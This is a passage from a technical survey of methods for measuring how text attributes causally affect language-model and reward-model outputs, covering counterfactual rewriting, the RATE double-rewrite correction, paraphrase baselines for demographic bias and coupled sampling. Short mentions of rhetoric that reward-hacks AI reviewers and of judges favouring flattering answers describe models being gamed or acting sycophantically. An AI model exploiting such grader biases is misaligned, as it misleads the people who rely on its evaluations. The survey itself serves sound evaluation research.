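The same data show how strongly each model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama respond weakly to demographic concepts, and suggest that later training to reduce bias is the cause. GPT-4o's results on the personal statements fit this, since gender changed its output less than any other model's. But in the nurse interviews, race changed GPT-4o's output more than any other model's. Llama responded about equally weakly to every concept in those interviews, including seniority and department, so its weak responses there are not specific to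 demographics.

### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB tests how well a method imitates human editors. Language models edit much as people do, making small changes to the existing text, so their rewrites resemble the human edits that CEBaB uses as its reference. In LIBERTy, the reference comes from a causal process that the rewriting model was never exposed to. Matched texts come from that same process, so they reflect it.

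Another experiment by Gat and colleagues supports the point about imitation. They had GPT-4 write tweets by people of different ages, genders and jobs, and then had it edit those tweets to make the reference versions. Rewriting by ChatGPT won again, with an error of 0.39 against 0.59 for the best matching method. This text was synthetic too, so synthetic text alone does not favour matching. It seems to matter more whether the reference comes from editing or from regeneration. (The test was hard on matching, however, because all the available matches were about a different subject from the original tweet.)

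The explanation also fits total effects. Gemini did not know the formulas behind this invented hospital, so it could not know that changing a nurse's gender sometimes moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. But an experimenter who wants the direct effect would want the department to stay the same.

Regeneration also changes other things. In one of Toker and colleagues' examples, an applicant's socioeconomic status goes from low to medium while her race, experience, gender, education and age stay the same. The new statement also says that she has led teams and increased client engagement, which the original did not. A model that scores applicants may well respond to those claims, and LIBERTy counts that response as part of the effect of socioeconomic status. A rewriter that changed only the phrase about her background would have isolated the attribute better but received a worse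 score. LIBERTy may therefore underrate rewriting as a way to find what one attribute does when the rest stays the same, though nobody has measured by how much.

The choice of language models probably biased the comparison too. GPT-4o wrote both the originals and the texts available for matching, but Gemini did the rewriting, so each rewrite may also change the style. Researchers could separate this effect from that of the rewriter not knowing the causal process by using GPT-4o for the rewriting or by giving the rewriter the formulas.

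The winning matching method had a further advantage because its encoder and one of the five explained models are both DeBERTa models trained to predict the label. The table gives each explained model's error distance, averaged over the three datasets.

| Explained model | Rewriting | Matching, general-purpose encoder | Matching, label-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
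| T5 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Matching with the label-trained encoder improved most on rewriting for DeBERTa and least for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged the personal statements, rewriting had the lower error, 0.43 against 0.50. With the general-purpose encoder, matching was only slightly more accurate than rewriting for most models, but it was clearly better at ordering the changes correctly. Much of the reversal's size therefore probably depends on the similarity between the encoder and the classifier, but the reversal does not depend entirely on that similarity.

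It is also odd that this encoder did so well. Suppose we want to know how losing a degree would affect the rating of an applicant whom the model rates as good. An encoder trained to predict ratings will tend to pick an applicant without a degree who is rated good for another reason, such as long experience, so the effect appears to be zero. This may be why the same kind of encoder did no better than random choice on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on labels produces more meaningful neighbours, but that doesn't explain why it failed to do so for CEBaB's restaurant reviews.

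The choice of prompt made little difference. In Toker and colleagues' results, a prompt that lists all the concepts and allows necessary adjustments had an error of 0.54. The prompt they chose, which names the confounders and mediators, had a slightly higher error of 0.57, although they call it the best of four.

All the language models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and several generations have followed. A current model may be much better at changing one attribute without changing the rest, but it still could not predict the formulas of an invented hospital. Neither ranking is therefore a safe guide for a new audit, and a researcher is better off checking the pairs directly.

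### Checking a set of pairs

The basic check is whether the edit changed the attribute. If an edit fails in 15% of pairs and has an effect of 2 points in the others, the average effect drops to 1.7 points. Human readers or a separate classifier can label the attribute in both versions without knowing which is the original. When Toker and colleagues checked this, annotators found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the generated texts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. Some of the reference effects for personal statements may therefore describe changes that a reader cannot see.

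To find out whether anything else changed, researchers can label the other attributes in both versions and count the differences. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) accept a rewrite only if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed. Otherwise the model is given an explanation of what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. Because the same model writes and judges the texts, it may miss its own mistakes, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues recommend adding human audits or other models as judges.

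This kind of count covers only the attributes on the list. It would have missed the applicant's new experience of leading teams, because leadership was not on the list. Reading a random sample of pairs side by side or comparing simple properties like length can catch such additions.

Goyal and colleagues propose two further tests of the estimated effects, one using an attribute that must matter, such as the digit itself for a classifier of handwritten digits, and one using an attribute that cannot matter, such as a dummy label assigned by coin toss. Their generator gave an effect of 0.152 for the digit, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy label. Failing either test is strong evidence that the estimates are wrong, but passing both does not show that they are right. For text, the nearest equivalent of the dummy label is the harmless rewording that Yang and colleagues use for comparison.

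Finally, the changed text should still be natural, or the model may react to its strangeness. Toker and colleagues asked annotators how likely it was that the same person wrote both texts, in parallel worlds that differed only in the concept. The average answer was 4.44 out of 5, and 4.07 for the personal statements. A text can read naturally and still fail the other checks, as the statement with the invented leadership experience does.

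## How can side effects of rewriting be corrected?

Language models seldom change only the attribute they are asked to change. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. If we then subtract the rewrite's score from the original's, the difference includes the effect of the corrections.

These *off-target changes* can be hard to notice when reading a pair, but Reber and colleagues detected them from the scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts to the opposite attribute value and then back again. If GPT-4o had changed only the attribute, the scores would have returned to their original values, but they did not for a set of chatbot answers rewritten for sentiment.

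The proposed correction, called RATE, uses the same two rewrites but compares them with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the language model, so both should be free of the original's typing errors.

### Rewriting twice

We can write Re(y, a) for the language model's version of text y with attribute value a. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rewrite each text to the opposite value.
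2. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
4. Average these differences.

```
text has the attribute:    f(Re(Re(y,0),1)) − f(Re(y,0))
text lacks the attribute:  f(Re(y,1)) − f(Re(Re(y,1),0))
```

The average over texts that have the attribute estimates the effect on the treated, and the average over the others estimates the effect on the untreated. The mean of the two, weighted by group size, estimates the overall effect.

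Reber and colleagues illustrate this with whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews and its rewrites the following scores.

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | It wsa great to see smoe | Yes | −7.6 |
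| First rewrite | Great to see some | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | It was great to see some | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. The difference between the two rewrites is 0.

Another review, about a film that "my girlfriend" brought round, had no planted errors. To make the review start with a vowel, GPT-4o wrote "An ex-girlfriend", which changes the facts. The second rewrite begins "My ex-girlfriend", so the mistake is in both texts that RATE compares and cancels out.

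The second rewrite adds little to the cost. Both rewrites of 25,000 reviews cost about $60 in total.

### Why the errors cancel

To see when this works, we can split the rest of the text into Z, which the language model leaves alone, such as the topic, and V, which it may change, such as the spelling. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

- *Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.* V has the same distribution after every rewrite, whether the language model was adding the attribute or removing it.
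- *Off-target changes add to the score without interaction.* The score is a sum, f(A, Z, V) = g(A, Z) + h(V).

If V0 belongs to a polite original, V1 to its first rewrite and V2 to its second, the two estimates are

```
single rewrite = g(1,Z) − g(0,Z) + h(V0) − h(V1)
double rewrite = g(1,Z) − g(0,Z) + h(V2) − h(V1)
```

The true effect is g(1,Z) − g(0,Z). V1 and V2 come from the same distribution, so h(V1) and h(V2) cancel on average, though they may differ within a pair. V0 comes from the dataset, so h(V0) generally does not cancel.

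We can try this on the 1,000 answers from the earlier typos example. Suppose the score is 2·polite − 3·typos, so politeness adds 2 points to every answer, and suppose the language model corrects all typos.

| | Polite answers | Impolite answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Single rewrite | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Double rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When an impolite answer with typos is rewritten, it gains 2 points for its new tone and 3 for its spelling, so the single rewrite gives an effect of 5. A polite answer with typos loses 2 and gains 3, so its score rises by 1 when it becomes impolite, and the estimated effect of politeness is −1. These errors would cancel in the overall average if typos were equally common in both groups. They are more common in impolite answers, so the single rewrite keeps part of the confounding that rewriting is supposed to remove. The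 plain difference between the groups would be 3.2, and the single rewrite removes exactly half of the excess over the true effect of 2.

### When the assumptions fail

The original version of the example breaks the additivity assumption, because politeness there adds only 1 point to an answer with typos. The true overall effect is 1.7. RATE still gives 2, because it compares only texts without typos. That is the right effect for clean answers but not for the answers in the dataset. (The single rewrite does worse, at 2.55.)

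The other assumption fails if the language model corrects all typos when it makes an answer polite but puts typos in 40% of its rude versions because it associates rudeness with sloppiness. Even with the additive score, RATE then gives 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2, which is as bad as the plain difference. Rewriting a third or fourth time would not help, since the polite versions would always have fewer typos than the rude ones.

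The first assumption also rules out drift, where the second rewrite adds to the off-target changes made by the first. If each rewrite smooths the text further and raises its score by 0.2 points, RATE gives an effect of 2.2 for polite answers and 1.8 for impolite ones. The overall average is still right if the groups are equally large, but the estimates for the treated and the untreated are wrong.

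Some drift between rewrites is likely, and two rounds may be too few for the text to settle. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) finds that when a model repeatedly refines an abstract, it makes most of its edits in the first few rounds, after which the text changes little. One check is to rewrite a third time and compare the average scores of the first and third rewrites, which should be equal because both have the same attribute value. But this would miss a model that alternates between two styles, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites research in which repeated paraphrasing often ended in such a two-step cycle.

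Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate. Experiments are needed to determine whether the rewrites do so for a particular language model and attribute.

### Tests with planted correlations

In the film-review experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words in reviews that start with a vowel. As that share rose, the plain difference and the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

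They then measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be near zero. They selected about 9,000 film reviews at a time, at first with equal numbers of long and short reviews among the positive and the negative ones. By the last selection, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain difference followed this correlation closely. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's did not move. (Reweighting could not have dealt with the last selection, because it contained no short positive or long negative reviews to count more heavily.)

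A third experiment measured how helpfulness affects a reward model's scores as helpful answers became more likely to be complex. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on the mix of answers. The plain difference grew, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, with RATE's the steadier.

The experiments are good evidence that RATE removes confounding, but weaker evidence that it estimates the size of an effect correctly, because the true effect was about zero in two of them and unknown in the third. A method that shrank every effect towards zero would also have done well in the first two.

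RATE also doesn't help when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. In one example, a chatbot asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. The question has no clear sentiment, and two rewrites turned it into one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

### Is length bias real?

Many researchers have reported that reward models favour long answers. When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in a plain comparison, and the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to fix biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, it improved on length less than the plain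 comparison suggests and may have started to penalise complexity.

The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer forum, along with their rewrites. When the original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in five cases, and the average advantage across all eight is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect, but they suggest that much of the apparent reward for length was a reward for GPT-4o's polish.

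They also show that length is hard to change on its own. One original was a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The first rewrite lengthened it by adding explanations, and the second shortened that version but kept some of them. The two rewrites may therefore differ less in length than the original and the first rewrite do, which would make RATE's estimate too small. If the second rewrite had dropped the explanations, the two rewrites would have differed in content as well as length.

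Later studies find that the effect of length depends on the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite to test four reward models on 100 questions for each of five attributes. The models preferred the longer version in only 60.1% of pairs, but the version with a list in 89.5%. They disagreed with human readers least often about lists, at about 15%, so people mostly shared the models' strongest preference. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Three language models acting as judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

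In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model solve school mathematics problems and then expand its correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model was more likely to prefer a correct solution to a wrong one when the correct one was long. Several newer models were less likely to prefer the correct solution when it was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. They rewrote each solution only once, but the same language model had written the short versions, so a difference in polish is less likely to explain the results than it would be if the originals were forum posts.

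An effect of length is not necessarily a fault. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

A developer also can't predict from an accurate estimate of an effect what will happen after removing it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The training had shifted from one feature that the reward model favours to another, and tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this shift.

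### Other ways to deal with side effects

We can also rewrite the original text once in each direction and compare the results, instead of rewriting it there and back. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, did this with 120 scientific papers, which five language models then reviewed. The table shows how changing two of the attributes affected the overall rating, compared with the original paper's rating.

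| Attribute | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |

Making the contributions less prominent also raised the rating, so some of the 0.192 probably comes from rewriting itself. If increasing prominence raises the rating as much as decreasing it lowers the rating, rewriting accounts for 0.12 and prominence for only 0.07. Each text goes through the language model only once, which avoids drift. However, the off-target changes must be the same in both directions, and the original must have the attribute to a moderate degree, since an answer that is already polite has no clear "more polite" counterpart.

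In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test proposed explanations of why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They add the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and accept the explanation only if the score rises in the first case and falls in the second. A language model may polish an answer while rewriting it, which could make a feature with no effect seem to raise the score. The same polish would also raise the score when the feature is removed, so the explanation would fail. When GPT-4o proposed the explanations for one reward model, 45.6% passed the test of adding the feature and 35.6% passed both tests. A real effect will also fail if it is smaller than the effect of polish.

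We can change some attributes without a language model. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of otherwise identical answers. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses rules that delete formatting, closing summaries or disclaimers and keep the remaining text word for word. But rules also make mistakes. Disclaimers made up 87% of the sentences that the disclaimer rule removed, and a rule for finding remarks aimed at the grader matched only legitimate content in all 20 cases.

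Another option is to discard pairs with off-target changes, but language models are unreliable at finding them. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four models on passages in which a qualifier had been changed, such as "often" to "always". The models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often when it was part of a broader rewrite than when it was the only edit. A checklist reduced these errors considerably, but one model still approved 19 of 80 altered passages.

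How much correction is necessary depends on the purpose. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, want a panel of language-model judges to respond less to surface features in general. They compare originals with single rewrites, find which combinations of the judges' scores move most, and give these less influence on the final score. If a rewrite meant to change the formatting also corrects the spelling, this does little harm, because spelling is another feature that the judges should usually ignore. What matters is whether the rewrite changes the quality of the answer. Shin and Sala don't cancel such errors, but prove a limit on the damage:

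```
error in the estimated pattern of sensitivity ≤ 2 · (systematic error + sampling error) / strength of the true sensitivity
```

Imperfect rewrites are therefore good enough for finding strong sensitivities, but can badly distort the estimates of weak ones.

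## How is an attribute's effect told apart from sensitivity to any rewording?

Yang and colleagues had a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer 919 medical exam questions about patients whose gender had no bearing on the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence in each question without touching the gender changed 14.1%. If both kinds of edit were equally likely to change an answer, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 27% of the time, so the result is not strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender in particular.

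A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. That gap is less likely to be due to chance (about 4%), but harmless rewording still changed four-fifths as many answers as the swap.

A gender swap also changes the wording of the input, so the output may change because of the new words rather than because of gender. The figures for paraphrases are a *rewording baseline*, the change in output caused by edits that keep the meaning and leave the attribute under study unchanged.

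### Matching the size of the edit

Paraphrases that change more words also change more answers. In a test on medical triage questions, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of a model's answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that altered 60% of the tokens changed 14%. The baseline therefore has to be about as extensive as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

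1. Measure what share of the tokens the targeted edit changes in each prompt.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase.
4. Measure how far each of the two edits moves the output from the original, and test whether the targeted edit moves it more.

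Their second baseline adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This is simpler, but the sentence's length cannot be matched to the edit's.

Matching worked well for small edits such as changing gender, where 98% of the paraphrases in the triage experiments were within the tolerance. Edits that made a patient's account more emotional or more hesitant typically changed over half of the tokens, and only about a fifth of the paraphrases for edits this large were within the tolerance. The rest changed too little, which makes the targeted edit's effect look somewhat larger than it is.

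### Three measures of change

The *flip rate* is the share of inputs for which the model's answer changes. It ignores changes in the model's confidence that leave the answer the same. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer before and after the edit:

```
JSD(P, Q) = ½·KL(P, M) + ½·KL(Q, M),   where M = ½·(P + Q)
KL(P, M)  = Σ P(k) · log2[ P(k) / M(k) ]
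```

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and k runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Neither measure shows the direction of a change, but the shift in log-odds does. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log[p/(1 − p)]. The table compares the measures for three edits to a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips? | JSD | Shift in log-odds |
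|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 → 0.95 | No | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 | −0.08 |

The flip rate counts only the last edit, which has by far the smallest effect. The JSD detects all three edits but does not distinguish the first two, whose effects are in opposite directions.

To average the signed shifts, Yang and colleagues fit a regression:

```
shift = β·d + error
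```

The shift is the log-odds after the targeted edit minus the log-odds after the baseline edit, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The coefficient β is the average shift, with the sign reversed for swaps to male. If there are equally many swaps each way, and the shift is −0.6 for swaps to female and +0.4 for swaps to male, then β is −0.5, and the drop of 0.1 common to both kinds of swap cancels out.

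### What remains after the comparison

Yang and colleagues first applied the baseline to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models' treatment decisions more than they influence human experts' decisions. Each description comes with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove all signs of it, add hesitant phrases like "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations.

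There were 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two versions of the Llama 3.1 model and five measures of change. The threshold for significance was the usual 5% divided by 12, to allow for the number of tests. Only five results were significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model. Colourful language changed that model's answers about managing at home more often than paraphrases did, by 17 percentage points. The gender edits produced no more change than either the paraphrases or the fixed sentence on any measure.

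They also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about loans, visas and similar matters, in which "yes" always favours the person. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) had used it to test Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Compared with a white 60-year-old man, Claude's answers favoured women, non-binary people and people of other races, and disfavoured older people. The Llama models showed similar patterns. The largest effect, for Black people, was +1.00 log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts with the white 60-year-old man changed the output significantly more than paraphrases did.

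A third dataset showed a clear effect. Two Qwen3 models classified 4,472 short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one, relative to paraphrasing it. The gender change flipped the answer less than one percentage point more often than a paraphrase did, because most answers had log-odds too far from zero for a shift of about half a unit to flip them. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the effect for the smaller model was still significant in the regression but no longer in the flip rate.

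Yang and colleagues checked whether the procedure detects an effect when there is one and reports none when there isn't. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrases did. As a negative control, they made the patient one year older and asked the same question. For the smaller model, one measure out of five narrowly reached the 5% threshold, and the others did not.

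Both controls are extreme cases, so the team also simulated effects of intermediate size. They took the models' real log-odds, added random noise to both edited versions, and added a further random shift to the version with the targeted edit. The JSD detected moderate shifts reliably, while the flip rate hardly did better than chance. Without the further shift, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

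The comparison is somewhat unfair to the flip rate, which used one randomly drawn answer per prompt, while the JSD used the exact probabilities. The simulated shifts also averaged zero, so the simulations do not show how well any measure detects an effect that always goes in the same direction.

### Random sampling is a separate source of variation

The scoring model of the earlier sections always gives the same text the same score, but a language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. The output can therefore vary because of sampling, the wording, or the attribute. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that sampling accounted for 10–34% of the variance in outputs.

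To separate the effect of sampling from that of wording, we can run the same prompt several times and compare how much the answers vary with how much they vary across wordings. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotype statements, wording the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. But models sometimes change their answer even to an identical prompt, and five attempts give more opportunities for a change than fewer would. For a fair comparison, they used three wordings and three identical calls on a subset of the statements. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases across wordings and in 6.3% across identical calls, even though the models were set to be as deterministic as possible.

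Yang and colleagues made a similar check on MedPerturb. They drew ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited version. If an edit had no effect, the 20 answers would be interchangeable, so the team shuffled them between the two versions 10,000 times and compared the shuffled differences with the actual difference. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers to the two versions differed by more than sampling noise could explain, including for gender swaps on two of the three questions with the larger model.

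Twelve of these 14 effects did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Repeated sampling alone would therefore have suggested many effects that may just be sensitivity to wording. However, the sampling test checks whether an edit has any effect, while the paraphrase test checks whether its effect is larger than that of another edit. A gender effect the same size as a paraphrase's would pass the first test and fail the second. The tests also used different data. The sampling test compared ten sampled answers per prompt, whereas two of the paraphrase test's five measures used exact probabilities and the other three used a majority vote over three sampled answers. Yang and colleagues do not work out how much each difference contributed to the twelve failures.

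Longer outputs may not have a short list of possible answers whose probabilities we can compare. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) proposes sampling many responses to each prompt, turning them into embeddings and testing whether the distribution of embeddings differs between prompts. This shows whether the prompts lead to different responses, but we still need a paraphrase that leaves the attribute unchanged to find out whether the attribute is responsible.

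### Using the same random draws for both prompts

Another way to deal with sampling noise is *coupled sampling*, in which both versions of a prompt get the same random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, implement it with the *Gumbel-max* method. The sampler gives every possible token t a random number u(t) and picks

```
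next token = the t with the largest value of log p(t) + u(t)
```

If the numbers are drawn fresh from the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability p(t) the model gave it. Using the same numbers for both prompts means the outputs can differ only if the probabilities differ.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.6 for the original prompt and 0.7 for the edited one.

| | Separate draws | Same draws |
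|---|---|---|
| Average difference in the share of "yes" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairs with different answers | 46% | 10% |
| Variance of the difference for one pair | 0.45 | 0.09 |

With the same draws, every "yes" to the original prompt remains a "yes", because that answer has become more likely. The average difference is unchanged, but we need only a fifth as many pairs to estimate it with the same precision. The gain comes from the covariance between the two outputs, as it did for counterfactual pairs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used coupling to compare different models on the same prompts, and needed up to 75% fewer samples.

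Setting the same random seed is enough if both runs start at the beginning of the answer. Chatzi and colleagues also change words in the middle of an output and continue from there. With the seed alone, the random draws in the two runs would no longer line up, so they store the state of the random number generator at each token. If the state wasn't stored, the method in *Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) can draw random numbers consistent with the text the model produced.

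Chatzi and colleagues used coupling to look for gender bias in Llama 3. They had the model invent people with attributes including age, sex, occupation and income, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The invented men and women had the same median income. But most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. The sample was only 114 invented people, so the result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

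Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to treating coupled outputs as the only correct answer to what a model would have generated. A language model defines the probability of each output for each prompt, and many samplers would reproduce these probabilities but give different outputs on individual runs. In the example above, the edit could change anywhere from 10% to 70% of the answers, depending on the sampler. The model itself gives no reason to prefer one of these figures, and Beckers argues that the sampler is an implementation detail that a causal description should leave out.

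On this view, the output is genuinely random given the prompt, and an observed output to one prompt tells us nothing about the output to another. To find out what a model might have said, we simply run it on the changed prompt:

```
P(counterfactual output y* | prompt x, output y, new prompt x*) = P(y* | x*)
```

This needs no access to the sampler, so it also works for commercial models. Beckers accepts that coupling is useful for some purposes but regards it as a bias towards similar outputs, which is unhelpful when searching for a small edit that changes the output a lot.

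The dispute affects the flip rate when answers are sampled. The table gives both 46% and 10% for the same model and the same edit, so a flip rate from sampled answers is hard to interpret unless we know how the draws were made. Average effects are unaffected because they depend only on the two sets of probabilities.

### Small changes in a consistent direction

Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2 in half of the prompts and lowers them by 2 in the other half. Suppose also that changing the attribute raises them by 2 in half of the prompts and has no effect in the rest.

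| Edit | Average size of the shift | Average signed shift | Standard error with 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Attribute | 1 | +1 | 0.1 |

The attribute causes only half as much change as paraphrasing, so a test of whether it causes *more change* will find nothing, however many prompts we add. Yet the attribute clearly pushes the answers towards "yes", which paraphrasing does not. The direction matters in practice because, if a bank's model reacts to wording, the effects on different applicants will tend to cancel out, but a shift against women will affect women as a group.

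All five measures that Yang and colleagues used on DiscrimEval ignore the direction of the change. They say their regression fits less neatly there because each contrast compares a group with one reference person instead of swapping an attribute both ways. But they had the log-odds for the reference, the contrast and the paraphrase, so they could have compared average signed shifts. Their result shows that the demographic edits did not change the output detectably *more* than paraphrases did, but not whether the edits changed it in a consistent direction.

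The published averages suggest that age, at least, had an effect beyond sensitivity to rewording. In the larger Llama model, the shift was between −0.05 and +0.10 for people aged 20 to 50, then −0.20 at 70, −0.54 at 80, −0.58 at 90 and −0.72 at 100. Sensitivity to any rewording would be unlikely to produce such a steady decline. The results for race are harder to judge. All four non-white groups scored higher than the white reference, by 0.69 to 1.00, but an oddly low score for that shared reference would increase all four differences.

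In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that many models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned White people than when they mentioned other groups. They suspect that unusual wording causes this, rather than a real bias. American texts often leave whiteness unstated, so "a white cartoonist" is a stranger phrase than "a cartoonist". Unusual wording could also lower the scores of DiscrimEval's explicitly white reference person. When Tamkin and colleagues conveyed race through names instead, the advantage of non-white people shrank, and for Black people it was no longer significant. This fits the explanation, but the advantage could also have shrunk because names are a weaker signal of race.

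A signed average can therefore show that an edit has a systematic effect without showing that the attribute causes it, because the edit changes other things too. Comparing the edit with ordinary paraphrases would not separate these effects either, because paraphrases don't introduce an unusual mention of race.

Signed tests also depend on the baseline if the edit goes in only one direction. Using 50 descriptions of patients in pain, Yang and colleagues estimated how changing a patient from white to Asian affected the log-odds that GPT-2, an older model, would grant treatment. The shift was −0.087 and highly significant relative to the fixed sentence, but −0.004 relative to paraphrases. The race edit was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the baselines. In the biographies, swaps went both ways, so a baseline's own effect largely cancelled and both baselines gave similar results.

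### What a null result leaves open

A test may find no significant excess over paraphrasing because it has too little data. In the experiment with 919 medical questions, the gender swap changed the small model's answers 0.8 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The reported 27% implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are also compatible with a true excess of 3 points. MedPerturb has only 100 patient descriptions, and DiscrimEval only 70 decisions.

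The baseline may also be too high, because paraphrases can alter the meaning. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a patient's "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing becomes a "fairly intense ache". The paraphrase changes a single token, as does the gender swap it is matched with, but it arguably makes the pain sound worse, so a model that reacts to it may be responding correctly to the text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make their tests conservative, and recommend reading null results as "not distinguishable from the baseline" rather than "no effect".

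Experimenters could reduce this problem by having doctors or other qualified readers discard paraphrases that change anything relevant. They could also use several paraphrases of each prompt, so that one unlucky word choice has less influence.

### Averaging over many wordings

Instead of comparing an effect with the effect of rewording, we can measure it under many wordings and average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of such an average. Without the terms for temperature and the choice of model, it is

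```
variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(items×wordings)/(N·V) + σ²(repeats)/(N·V·R)
```

for N inputs, V wordings and R repeated runs of each combination. More inputs do not shrink the second term. Suppose the effect of politeness has a variance of 1 between answers and 0.04 between wordings of the instructions, and ignore the last two terms. With 1,000 answers and one wording, the standard error is 0.20. With 100,000 answers it is still 0.20, but with 1,000 answers and ten wordings it is 0.07.

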